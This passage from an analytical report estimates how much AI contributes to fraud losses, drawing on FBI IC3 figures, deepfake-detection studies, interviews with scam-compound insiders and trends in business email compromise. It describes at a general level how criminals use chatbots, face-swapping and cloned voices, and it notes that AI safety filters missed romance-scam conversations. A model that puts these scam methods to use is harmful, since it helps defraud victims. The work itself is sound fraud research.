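Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, also used invented voices, but had them read the opening lines of scam calls, with pauses and "um". Their 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. But the study used only two human speakers, so a couple of odd recordings could have produced this result.

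Other research suggests that people have a modest ability at best to detect cloned voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 papers and found that many reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. A meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) found an average of 62%, though from only eight results. One experiment in the 12-paper review is closer to the "grandparent" scam because the listeners knew the speaker, and they recognised a clone of their own professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. Practice may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy.

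Victims of a real call would probably do worse than these listeners, most of whom knew that some voices were fake. But people who fail to spot a clone don't necessarily pay. For years, callers posing as grandchildren took money without cloning anyone's voice, by sounding upset and saying little. How much cloning increases losses depends on how many more people pay when the voice sounds like the person being impersonated, and none of these studies measured that. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), people playing company staff took calls without knowing the callers were AI. Bhatti and colleagues report that the callers extracted sensitive information "at substantial rates". But the participants were guarding information the researchers had given them, and had none of their own money at stake.

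### The Hong Kong video call

In the best-known case of AI-enabled fraud, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in January 2024 about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call on which the chief financial officer and several colleagues appeared. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after checking with head office. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the criminals had made the likenesses from publicly available video and audio, apparently in advance.

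The case shows that scammers can use faked video to get a large payment from a company even when the employee is already suspicious. The call seems to have removed the employee's doubts, so the loss was probably AI-caused and not just AI-linked. The case also shows that scammers can sometimes move large sums through only a few bank accounts, here about $5 million per account.

The Hong Kong case can't show how often such frauds succeed, because nobody knows how many similar calls failed and the case became famous for its large loss. It also doesn't show that criminals need video to steal from companies. Business email compromise (BEC), in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier by email, was already a large crime before convincing video fakes existed. Victims who reported to IC3 in 2025 lost $3.0 billion to BEC, and the Hong Kong loss equals less than 1% of that sum.

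### The case that labour is the limit

Most of the effort in a modern scam goes into talking to people. Squire cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams. In the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, about 260 of the 300 staff did nothing but talk to targets.

The compounds ration this work, which suggests that labour is scarce. Workers ask early about a target's job, family and investments, and managers drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply. A gang with unlimited free labour would have no reason to drop them. Cormac Herley, an economist of online crime at Microsoft Research, made a similar argument in 2012 about emails from supposed Nigerian princes. Each reply takes the scammer hours of work, he argued, so the sender tells an absurd story that only the most gullible will answer.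 If AI can do that work at almost no cost, scammers can use believable stories and talk to everyone who answers.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers still cost less than AI models. All 34 insiders interviewed in that period mentioned AI, but mainly for translation and drafting, and experiments with one worker running many chats at once were rare. Squire's figures suggest that AI has since become very cheap, although a delivery-fee scam takes a few messages and a romance scam takes weeks. A compound also costs more than its wages, since it needs buildings, guards and official protection, and police can raid it.

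Using AI for the conversations would also move the bottleneck to a later stage of the scam. If AI replaced all 260 workers and delivered ten times as many trusting victims, the remaining 40 or so people would have to close ten times as many deals while also running the business and laundering the proceeds. Takings would rise, but by less than tenfold unless the gang hired more specialists or trusted AI with the final stage.

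### The case that laundering and attention are the limits

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, studied criminals who had plenty of stolen bank passwords but still struggled to get money. US banks must refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives stolen funds and passes them on.

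In one example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the bank discovers the fraud, it reverses the first transfer and the victim gets the $9,000 back. The thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule is $8,100 in debt. A thief can usually use each mule for only one transfer.

Mules were far scarcer than passwords. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Criminals offered passwords at no more than about 5% of the money in the accounts, which makes sense only if emptying the accounts was the hard part. Florêncio and Herley also list five thefts from organisations in which banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of $5.0 million (own calculation). If mules limit fraud in this way, an AI that steals ten times as many passwords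 would add almost nothing to losses.

This evidence covers only unauthorised transfers from American consumers' bank accounts. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the bank often has no duty to refund, but mules still matter. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes criminals routing these payments through the accounts of unwitting people recruited with job offers or romance, and models a gang's accounts as a limited pool that defenders can deplete.

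Cryptocurrency weakens the limit much more. A victim can send it straight to the criminal's wallet, and no bank can reverse the transfer. More than half the losses reported to IC3 in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered over $75 billion through scam-linked cryptocurrency accounts in four years. The gangs still have to turn the coins into ordinary money, but a system that can handle such sums is far less of a bottleneck than the one in 2010. AI may also loosen the limit on bank transfers, because recruiting a mule is itself a scam. The recruiter contacts many people, tells a plausible story about a job and wins their trust, and AI makes all of this cheaper. But banks can still freeze each mule's account after a few payments.

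Victims' attention is a separate limit. Florêncio and Herley compare online theft to overfishing. Anyone can join in, so new thieves arrive until theft pays no better than other work. People who keep receiving fake emails become more careful, and banks have a reason to spend more on detection. If gangs send ten times as many messages and people reply a fifth as often, replies only double. At Czybik and colleagues' university, 5% to 7% of staff clicked in two exercises in 2024, and about 4% clicked on a similar email in the later test. The drop is consistent with growing wariness, though absent staff may explain some of it. But overcrowding mainly lowers each thief's profit, so total losses can keep rising even if most thieves earn little.

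The limits probably differ by type of scam. For bank transfers, the need for mule accounts is likely to offset much of any gain from AI. Cryptocurrency investment scams, which take the most money, seem to be limited more by labour and victims' savings than by laundering, and AI directly relaxes only the labour limit.

### Evidence that would decide

Launderers' commissions would be the best evidence of whether scams are limited by labour or by the supply of accounts and wallets for moving stolen money. If accounts and wallets are scarce, AI will increase the amount of stolen money passing through them, and the people who control them will charge more. If labour was the limit, takings should grow while commissions stay about the same. Police and blockchain analysts sometimes see these prices, but nobody publishes a regular series.

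AI should also change the mix of victims, because cheaper conversations make it worth pursuing people with less money. The number of victims should therefore rise faster than the average loss. In IC3's data, increases in the average loss accounted for most of the growth in total losses after 2020, but in 2025 the number of complaints grew faster than the average loss. That fits the labour argument, though it is only one year's data.

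Raids on scam compounds offer a natural experiment. If reported losses fall in the months after a large compound closes, human workers still matter. If losses hold steady, other compounds or AI may have taken over the work. To tell which, investigators would need to know how many workers the remaining gangs employ.

Banks could provide the most direct test by comparing losses from scams paid by bank transfer and by cryptocurrency in the same country. Payment delays and account freezes mainly affect bank transfers. If bank transfer losses level off while cryptocurrency losses keep growing, the ability to move money is limiting losses. If both keep growing at the same pace despite tighter bank controls, moving money is no longer the bottleneck Florêncio and Herley described.

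## How much fraud involves AI and how fast the share is growing

AI's effect on total fraud losses depends on how many scams use it as well as how much it adds to the takings of each one. The only official American count of such scams covers 2025 complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Analysts labeled 22,364 of those complaints "AI Related," with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

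### The FBI's first count

The table shows the label's share of several crime types, calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | Labelled complaints | Share of the type's complaints | Labelled losses, $ million | Share of the type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | 632.0 | 7.3% |
| BEC | 135 | 0.5% | 30.3 | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | 19.5 | 0.9% |
| Romance | 626 | 2.7% | 19.0 | 2.0% |
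| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| Counterfeits and intellectual property | 63 | 2.6% | 10.1 | 37.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 7.1 | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | 893.3 | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the losses labelled as AI-related. The odd figure for counterfeits and intellectual property probably comes from one or two very large claims, since only 63 complaints in that category have the label.

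The average loss in AI-labelled complaints is about $39,900, twice the $20,300 average for the rest. Much of the gap arises because investment scams, which cause large losses whatever tools the criminals use, make up 19% of labelled complaints and only 7% of the others. Among investment scams alone, the averages are about $145,000 and $117,000, a gap of 24% (own calculations). Even that gap may not be an effect of AI, because people who lost more may write longer complaints and be more likely to mention AI.

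The FBI's AI label covers only complaints that mention AI, so it misses victims who never noticed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which participants mistook AI-generated text for human writing 77% of the time, and scam victims have less reason than study participants to suspect AI. The label also counts scams that advertised AI without using it. This overcounting is probably largest in investment scams, which account for most of the labelled losses, but the FBI doesn't separate these complaints from those about scams that used AI.

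The FBI reports that investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion, of which $632 million was labelled as involving AI. The FBI and SecureWorld both conclude from this gap that many victims don't realise AI may be involved, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Evidence that victims are missing it has to come from elsewhere, mainly from people who have worked in the scams.

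The FBI's figures are also inconsistent. Its tables of labelled complaints by crime type contain only 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves out 40% of the complaints and 11% of the money (own calculation). The tables should cover every labelled complaint, because each complaint has one crime type and analysts can add a descriptor only after choosing it. The tables for all IC3 complaints leave out 24% of complaints and 3% of the money, which suggests that many complaints never get a crime type. That would contradict the rule about descriptors, and the FBI doesn't explain the gaps. The FBI also gives two totals for labelled complaints that mention cryptocurrency, $659 million in one table and $742 million in another.

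None of this moves the overall share far from 4%, but switching tables from one year to the next could be mistaken for growth or decline. There is no trend to measure yet because IC3 didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024. The first comparison will be between 2025 and 2026, and any increase could come from victims getting better at noticing AI.

### From linked losses to caused losses

Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not measure how much money AI had cost victims. Suppose there are 100 scams, each of which would take $1,000 without AI. Half use AI and take 1.5 times as much. The 50 ordinary scams take $50,000 and the 50 AI scams take $75,000, so AI-linked losses are 60% of the $125,000 total. But the AI scams would have taken $50,000 without AI, so AI-caused losses are $25,000, or 20% of the total.

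In general, if a share u of scams use AI and each takes m times as much as it otherwise would:

AI-linked share of losses = um / (1 + u(m − 1))

AI-caused share of losses = u(m − 1) / (1 + u(m − 1))

Both formulas have the same denominator, which is total losses as a multiple of what they would be without AI. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the AI-caused share as the AI-linked share multiplied by (m − 1)/m. If m is 1.5, a third of AI-linked losses are AI-caused, regardless of how many scams use AI.

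| Share of scams using AI (u) | Takings multiplier (m) | AI-linked share | AI-caused share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 71% | 43% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 91% | 8% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 93% | 31% |

AI causes much smaller losses if nine in ten scams use it for a slight gain than if half use it for a large gain. A headline that AI "is involved in" most fraud could describe either case.

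The formulas assume that the number of scams stays the same. If AI makes it worthwhile to run scams that nobody would otherwise have run, everything those scams take is AI-caused. Let a be the number of extra scams as a share of the original number, and suppose they also take m times the ordinary amount. Then:

AI-caused share = (u(m − 1) + am) / (1 + u(m − 1) + am)

With u at 0.5 and m at 1.5, a 20% increase in scams would raise the AI-caused share from 20% to 35%, but the AI-linked share only from 60% to 68% (own calculations). The formula overstates AI's effect if some of the extra victims would have lost the same savings to a different gang.

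m compares the same scam with and without AI. Comparing scams that use AI with scams that don't can give a different number, because the two groups may differ in size, skill and type of victim.

### Why adoption stops adding growth

New tools usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the people who haven't adopted them run out. Plotted over time, the share of users makes an S. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

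u(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here u(t) is the share using the tool at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, r sets the speed, and e is about 2.718. When the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of e^r every year. If that ratio triples each year, adoption goes from 10% to 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%.

The table follows that path and assumes that AI raises each scam's takings by half throughout (own calculations).

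| Year | Scams using AI | Total losses, as a multiple of losses without AI | Growth in losses from wider use that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.05 | – |
| 1 | 25% | 1.13 | 7% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.25 | 11% |
| 3 | 75% | 1.38 | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 1.45 | 5% |
| 5 | 96% | 1.48 | 2% |
| 6 | 99% | 1.49 | 1% |

Wider use of AI adds most to growth in the middle of the adoption curve and almost nothing by year 6, even though AI-caused losses are highest then. A forecast that extended the growth measured in years 2 and 3 over a decade would be far too high.

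The table also implies that AI adoption alone can raise losses by at most 50%, a one-time increase from no use to universal use. Losses reported to IC3 rose 26% in 2025 alone. They also rose almost 2.5-fold between 2020 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so chatbots can't explain that rise.

Losses can keep growing after adoption levels off if the tools improve. If every scam already uses AI, raising m from 1.5 to 2 would increase losses by a third. That could happen fast, because criminals who already use a chatbot can benefit from a better one by switching models. Extra scams could also keep losses growing. Over ten years, the assumptions about m and new scams therefore matter more than the exact shape of the adoption curve.

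### AI in scam emails

The best measurements of criminal AI use come from email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda Networks detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be sure whether a person or a chatbot wrote a particular email. But chatbots wrote almost no emails before ChatGPT's release, so if a detector flags one from that period, it is almost certainly a false alarm. The study used these older emails, along with AI emails generated for the purpose, to calibrate three detectors, and took its headline figures from the most precise one.

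Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise (BEC) emails were AI-generated by April 2025. All three detectors used showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. The article notes that the BEC share grew much more slowly, and that BEC senders target one senior person with a payment request. Because they send only a few careful emails, they have less to gain from a tool that writes in bulk.

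The estimates are conservative because detectors miss some AI text. For example, if a hypothetical detector catches 80% of AI emails, wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and flags 40% of a batch, the true AI share is (40 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 49%. The figures may also be low because the sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past filters, the emails Barracuda missed would include a higher share of AI text.

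The spam figure is of limited use for forecasting losses because it counts emails, including unwanted advertising, while a small number of successful frauds take most of the money. The BEC figure is more useful because every email it counts is an attempted fraud, of a type that cost reported victims $3.0 billion in 2025.

Extending these two points along a logistic curve requires a starting share, which the false alarms make hard to measure. If AI produced 1% of each group when ChatGPT appeared, and the ceiling is 100%, spam would have reached 90% by mid-2026, and BEC would reach 50% in late 2026 and 90% in late 2028. If the starting share was 0.1%, BEC would have reached 50% in early 2026 and would reach 90% a year later (own calculations). The choice of starting share, which nobody can check, therefore moves the date when BEC reaches 90% by a year and a half.

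Later measurements may also be less reliable. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) found that detectors trained on examples of AI text perform much worse on text from models that weren't in their training data. The other main kind looks for statistical patterns without needing training examples, but its results depend heavily on which model the analyst substitutes for the one that wrote the text. If the measured share of AI emails levels off, criminals' use of AI may have stopped growing, or they may have switched to models that the detectors recognize less well.

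It is even harder to tell how many scam text messages involve AI. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analyzed mobile scams that people posted on Reddit and found that more than 95% of them resembled one another in content but not in sentence structure. This pattern would result if a gang asked a chatbot to reword one script many times, but people can reword scripts too. The researchers say they could not tell the two apart or estimate how much influence AI had.

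The email study allows a rough check on the FBI's AI label. If AI-written BEC emails succeed as often as others, about 14% of BEC complaints in 2025 should have involved AI text, but analysts labelled only 0.5%. That would mean the label is applied to about one AI case in 25 (own calculation). The same correction can't apply to investment scams, where 6% of complaints carry the label, because 25 times 6% is 150%. Either investment victims are far better at noticing AI, perhaps because they see fake celebrity videos, or many of those complaints are about AI as bait.

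The way criminals used AI suggests that many of these emails would have worked without it. Barracuda says that the AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, and that some looked like rewordings of a single message, as if the sender were testing which wording got through. They were no more urgent in tone than emails written by people. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said in Columbia Engineering's account that attackers were using AI to improve the quality of emails "rather than altering attack strategies". Asaf Cidon, Hao's supervisor, went further in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, saying that nobody needed to worry about AI-generated spam for now, as long as it remained text. In terms of the formulas, u was rising fast for email while m may have stayed close to 1. m was probably higher for senders who wrote poor English, and this could change once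 BEC gangs routinely add cloned voices.

### AI inside the scam compounds

All 34 insiders from romance-baiting scams whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Thirty said workers reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers asked AI to rewrite rough drafts in the style of, for example, an upper-class professional, or to reply to messages they pasted in from victims. They also used it to translate into languages including Arabic, Spanish and French. The researchers classed these uses as routine, along with face-swapping in short "verification" video calls, meaning that at least 75% of the interviewees described them. Under 35% described experiments with automation, such as machine-written opening messages or one worker using AI to answer several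 victims at once. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

| Use of AI reported by insiders | How common |
|---|---|
| Polishing, translating and drafting messages | Routine (75% or more) |
| Face-swapping in brief video calls | Routine (75% or more) |
| AI-written greetings, shared prompt libraries, parallel chats | Emerging (under 35%) |
| Full automation of trust-building or of the whole scam | No reports |

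Adoption of AI for light uses inside these compounds seems to be near its ceiling already. Adoption for automation, which could raise the number of victims much more, was still at an early stage in 2025. A single adoption figure covering both will be close to 100% and will hide the part that is still growing.

The 34 people interviewed are not a random sample. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, which was probably the only safe way to do it, and some may have worked in the same compounds. Knowing that every worker uses ChatGPT also isn't enough to work out how many conversations depend on it.

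These workers use AI much as office workers do, translating and drafting with the same consumer chatbots. That helps explain the speed of adoption, because a gang needs no special equipment or criminal supplier. Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to follow legitimate firms into heavier automation once they see competitors' profits rise. Worry about chatbots' factual errors holds some businesses back, but scammers have little reason to care about them. However, a compound saves less by automating than a business does, because a trafficked worker costs less than a salaried one. Where criminal data are missing, the spread of AI through ordinary offices is therefore a fair guide to fraudsters' light use of AI, but not to their automation.

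### Criminal markets and company reports

Some gangs buy specialised AI tools, and some of that trade is visible online. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) reported that mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups in Southeast Asia rose by more than 600% across the online platforms it monitored in the first half of 2024. UNODC did not state the starting level, so the rise could be from 10 posts to 70. Mentions also include advertising, and sellers of new tools advertise hardest before they have many customers. A later UNODC release, reproduced in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, describes online marketplaces that supply AI and deepfake technology alongside stolen data and money laundering.

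UNODC's estimates of scam losses can't be used to calculate a growth rate because they cover different losses, and neither separates out AI. In 2024, UNODC estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports a newer estimate of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for 2025, but that figure covers the combined losses from scams by groups whose reach extends far beyond Asia.

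Blockchain firms can directly see some of the AI purchases scammers make. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) gave a Senate committee estimates from Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to police forces and banks. Chainalysis compared scams whose wallets had paid Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models with scams whose wallets hadn't.

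| Chainalysis estimate | Scams with visible payments to AI sellers | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The much-quoted ratio of 4.5 in the first row is not a good estimate of m, because it compares different gangs, and bigger gangs are more likely to buy every kind of tool. If it were m, and half of all scams used AI, AI would have caused 64% of losses (own calculation). In the same testimony, scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of fake websites, took 688 times as much as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A kit could not plausibly multiply a given gang's income by 688, so gang size must explain much of the difference.

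The other rows support this. Daily revenue and the number of transfers were both about nine times higher, so the typical payment was about the same size, although this is a rough comparison because one figure is a median and the other an average. Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, but a gang with nine times as many workers would produce the same numbers.

The comparison group is also a problem, because it could well contain plenty of AI users. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so the compound workers with consumer ChatGPT accounts could well fall into the "other" group. The ratio therefore compares gangs that buy specialised tools with cryptocurrency to everyone else, and doesn't show what share of scams use AI.

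INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". INTERPOL may have taken this figure from Chainalysis, which reports the same multiple. If so, it presented takings as profit and a difference between gangs as an effect of AI.

AI companies publish threat reports about accounts they have closed for fraud. These reports are good evidence of how criminals use a product, but they can't show what share of fraud involves AI, because a company sees only its own users and counts only those it catches. It may catch few of the users who run romance-baiting scams. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used safety filters, including OpenAI's, over romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of them. Taken alone, a request to translate a friendly message is harmless.

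### A range for today's share

No source measures the AI-linked share of American fraud losses, so any estimate relies on evidence for some types of fraud and judgement for others. The table applies low and high guesses of the 2026 share to the losses IC3 recorded for cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, the latest full year (own calculations). "Using AI" here includes light uses such as translation.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025, $ billion | AI-linked share, low | AI-linked share, high |
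|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8.6 | 40% | 90% |
| BEC | 3.0 | 20% | 70% |
| Tech support | 2.1 | 10% | 50% |
| Romance | 0.9 | 40% | 90% |
| Government impersonation | 0.8 | 10% | 50% |
| Other cyber-enabled fraud | 2.1 | 10% | 50% |
| Total | 17.7 | 28% | 75% |

The interviews support high figures for investment and romance scams. The low values allow for gangs outside the compounds and for conversations in which a worker didn't use AI. For BEC, the two logistic curves give about 40% and 67% for the middle of 2026, and the low value allows for a slowdown after April 2025. The ranges for tech support scams, government impersonation and other cyber-enabled fraud are little more than guesses because the evidence is so thin, but these categories make up only 29% of the money.

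A central estimate of about half seems reasonable. The FBI's label would then catch roughly one AI-linked dollar in ten.

The shortcut also needs a value for m to estimate AI-caused losses. If AI mostly polishes messages, m could be as low as 1.1. The compliance rates in the romance-baiting experiment imply about 2.6, but the experiment was small and involved no money, so 2 is a more cautious upper value. Combining the extremes gives an AI-caused share between about 3% and 38%. If half of losses are AI-linked and m is 1.3, the share is about 12%, or $2 billion of the $17.7 billion (own calculations). These figures are too low if AI has already added many scams that nobody would otherwise have run.

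The bottom of that range is about $450 million, so AI could have caused as little as half of the $893 million in losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related.

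## Business email compromise and other past waves of fraud

As the last section showed, a new tool can raise losses for only a few years as it spreads, unless it keeps improving or makes new scams worthwhile. Past frauds give some idea of how long booms last in practice. Business email compromise (BEC) is the best recorded of them because IC3 has published annual figures for BEC complaints and losses since 2015.

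### How the method changed

In 2010, IC3 started receiving complaints that described BEC, according to the FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report*. The victims were American companies with long-standing suppliers in Asia. Criminals sent them new bank details for the next invoice, using imitation emails, intercepted faxes or phone calls. From 2013, criminals hacked or imitated the email accounts of chief executives and finance chiefs and told staff to wire money. By 2015 some were posing as lawyers and demanding secret or urgent transfers.

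Criminals later turned to other targets. In 2016 they asked for employees' W-2 forms, the wage statements that Americans use to file their taxes. In 2017 they concentrated on property sales, where a buyer expects an email with payment instructions. The FBI's *2018 Internet Crime Report* describes criminals posing as bosses and asking staff to buy gift cards. A year later the common trick was an email asking the payroll department to send an employee's wages to a new account.

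Faked voices appeared in BEC well before the Hong Kong case of 2024. The FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report* describes criminals who used an executive's hijacked email account to invite staff to an online meeting. They showed a still photograph of the executive, with no sound or with deepfake audio, blamed a bad connection and told the staff to wire money.

### Eleven years of losses

The table combines figures from IC3's annual reports. The exact loss for 2017 comes from Security Affairs, and we calculated the last two columns.

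| Year | Complaints | Losses, $ million | Change in losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7,837 | 246 | – | $31,400 |
| 2016 | 12,005 | 361 | +46% | $30,000 |
| 2017 | 15,690 | 676 | +88% | $43,100 |
| 2018 | 20,373 | 1,298 | +92% | $63,700 |
| 2019 | 23,775 | 1,777 | +37% | $74,700 |
| 2020 | 19,369 | 1,867 | +5% | $96,400 |
| 2021 | 19,954 | 2,396 | +28% | $120,100 |
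| 2022 | 21,832 | 2,742 | +14% | $125,600 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | 2,947 | +7% | $137,100 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | 2,770 | −6% | $129,200 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | 3,047 | +10% | $123,000 |

Losses from business email compromise grew 64% a year from 2015 to 2019 and 6% a year from 2021 to 2025. Prices rose about 19% over the second period, so losses rose only 7% in constant dollars. The boom started abruptly. Losses rose only 9% in 2015, based on the $226 million that WeLiveSecurity (2018) reports for 2014.

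A forecaster who extended the 2015–2019 growth rate would have predicted BEC losses of about $34 billion for 2025, 11 times the reported figure (own calculation).

The number of complaints tripled between 2015 and 2019 but has risen only 4% since. Almost all the growth in total losses after 2019 came from larger average losses, which peaked in 2023.

### How much of the early growth was new counting?

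The FBI published three figures for 2015 losses to business email compromise (BEC): $246 million in its table of crime types, more than $263 million in its text on BEC, and nearly $275 million in its introduction. The last figure includes email account compromise, a version of the scam aimed at individuals. Annual totals from 2016 onward also cover both versions, so $275 million is the fairer starting point. Using it instead of $246 million lowers average annual growth through 2019 from 64% to 59%.

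The FBI also broadened its definition of BEC. In 2018 it described BEC as a scam on people who make wire transfers. Its *2019 Internet Crime Report* replaced wire transfers with any "transfer of funds", which fits payroll fraud better. In 2018 the FBI had described payroll diversion separately, with about 100 complaints and $100 million in losses. If it counted those losses outside BEC in 2018 and inside BEC in 2019, the change would explain at most a fifth of the growth in BEC losses in 2019 (own calculation).

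Reporting probably rose too. The FBI's *2016 Internet Crime Report* quotes the bureau's Boston office as saying that changes to the complaint form had made BEC complaints easier to review. Complaints to IC3 about all crimes rose 62% between 2015 and 2019. If that increase came entirely from victims becoming more willing to report, and BEC victims did so to the same degree, actual BEC losses grew by 41% to 45% a year, depending on the starting figure (own calculation).

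The FBI also gave companies a new reason to report fraud. In February 2018 it set up a Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before the criminals move the money on. A company that has just lost $500,000 has much more to gain from the team's help than one that has lost $500. The average reported BEC loss rose 48% that year, and some of that rise may reflect more victims of large losses coming forward.

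Krebs on Security (2017) put actual BEC losses for 2016 at about $2.4 billion by applying the FBI's estimate that 15% of fraud victims tell law enforcement. That rate is a share of people, not dollars, and companies may behave differently. But if it is roughly right, BEC was already a multibillion-dollar crime when reported losses were $361 million, and the later boom came partly from more victims reporting. Reporting can't plausibly have risen from 15% to 100%, however, so a good part of the growth was real.

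### Why growth slowed

The FBI's freezes are the best-measured defence. The success rates below are the share of the money at stake that banks froze, and the last column is my own calculation.

| Year | Cases | Money at stake, $ million | Frozen, $ million | Success rate | Frozen money compared with all BEC losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from February) | 1,061 | 257 | 193 | 75% | 15% |
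| 2019 | 1,307 | 384 | 305 | 79% | 17% |
| 2021 | 1,726 | 443 | 328 | 74% | 14% |
| 2022 | 2,838 | 591 | 433 | 73% | 16% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | 1,164 | 679 | 58% | 22% |

The 2025 row includes transfers abroad and more cases of other frauds, such as tech support scams, so it isn't comparable with the rest. In the earlier years the frozen share barely changed, while growth in BEC losses fell from 92% to 14%. The freezes therefore can't explain the slowdown by themselves, although the frozen share doesn't include recalls that banks arranged without the FBI.

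Account freezes may matter more for using up criminals' bank accounts than for the money they recover. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the account frozen. The account holder was the victim of another scam and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the office's bank recalled the money. A gang with plenty of accounts would probably not have directed $6 million to one that was already frozen. The shortage of money mules that Florêncio and Herley found in 2011 seems to constrain BEC as well, since 86% of BEC payments reported in 2025 were bank transfers.

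Staff checks probably helped too. The FBI has long advised companies to confirm any change of bank details by phoning a known number. Its *2022 Internet Crime Report* describes criminals faking the phone numbers of real businesses so that they could "confirm" the details themselves. This suggests that many victims had started to check.

Two-step login, which asks for a code as well as a password, makes it harder to hijack an email account, but it doesn't stop a criminal from writing to staff from an address that looks almost the same as the boss's. IC3 doesn't count hijacked accounts and lookalike addresses separately, so its figures can't show how much difference two-step login made.

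A limited supply of large payments may also have slowed the growth of this fraud. American companies transfer trillions of dollars a year, but few payments are large, due soon and changeable by a single email, and companies guard those most closely. The steady number of complaints since 2018 fits this explanation and the shortage of accounts equally well. Account shortages and staff checks together seem the most likely causes, but nobody has tested them against each other.

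AI has not so far restarted the rapid growth in losses from business email compromise (BEC). These losses grew less than 2% a year from 2023 to 2025, while the AI-written share of BEC emails rose towards the 14% that Barracuda measured.

### Investment and tech support scams have kept growing

Investment scams were a minor category when BEC was booming. Reported losses from investment scams were $119 million in 2015 and $222 million in 2019, then rose 39-fold in six years.

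| Year | Complaints | Losses, $ million | Change in losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,788 | 336 | +51% | $38,300 |
| 2021 | 20,561 | 1,456 | +333% | $70,800 |
| 2022 | 30,529 | 3,312 | +127% | $108,500 |
| 2023 | 39,570 | 4,570 | +38% | $115,500 |
| 2024 | 47,919 | 6,571 | +44% | $137,100 |
| 2025 | 72,984 | 8,649 | +32% | $118,500 |

Losses grew at a compound annual rate of 91% from 2020 to 2025, but the rate since 2022 has been 38% (own calculations). Most of the rise came from the cryptocurrency version of the scam, in which losses grew from $907 million in 2021 to $2.57 billion in 2022 and $7.2 billion in 2025.

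Some of the early growth may again be relabelling. In 2021 the FBI received more than 4,325 romance complaints that also involved investments and cryptocurrency, with losses of $429 million. The next year, romance losses fell by $220 million while investment losses rose by $1.9 billion. Even moving all $429 million from romance to investment would explain less than a quarter of that rise (own calculation).

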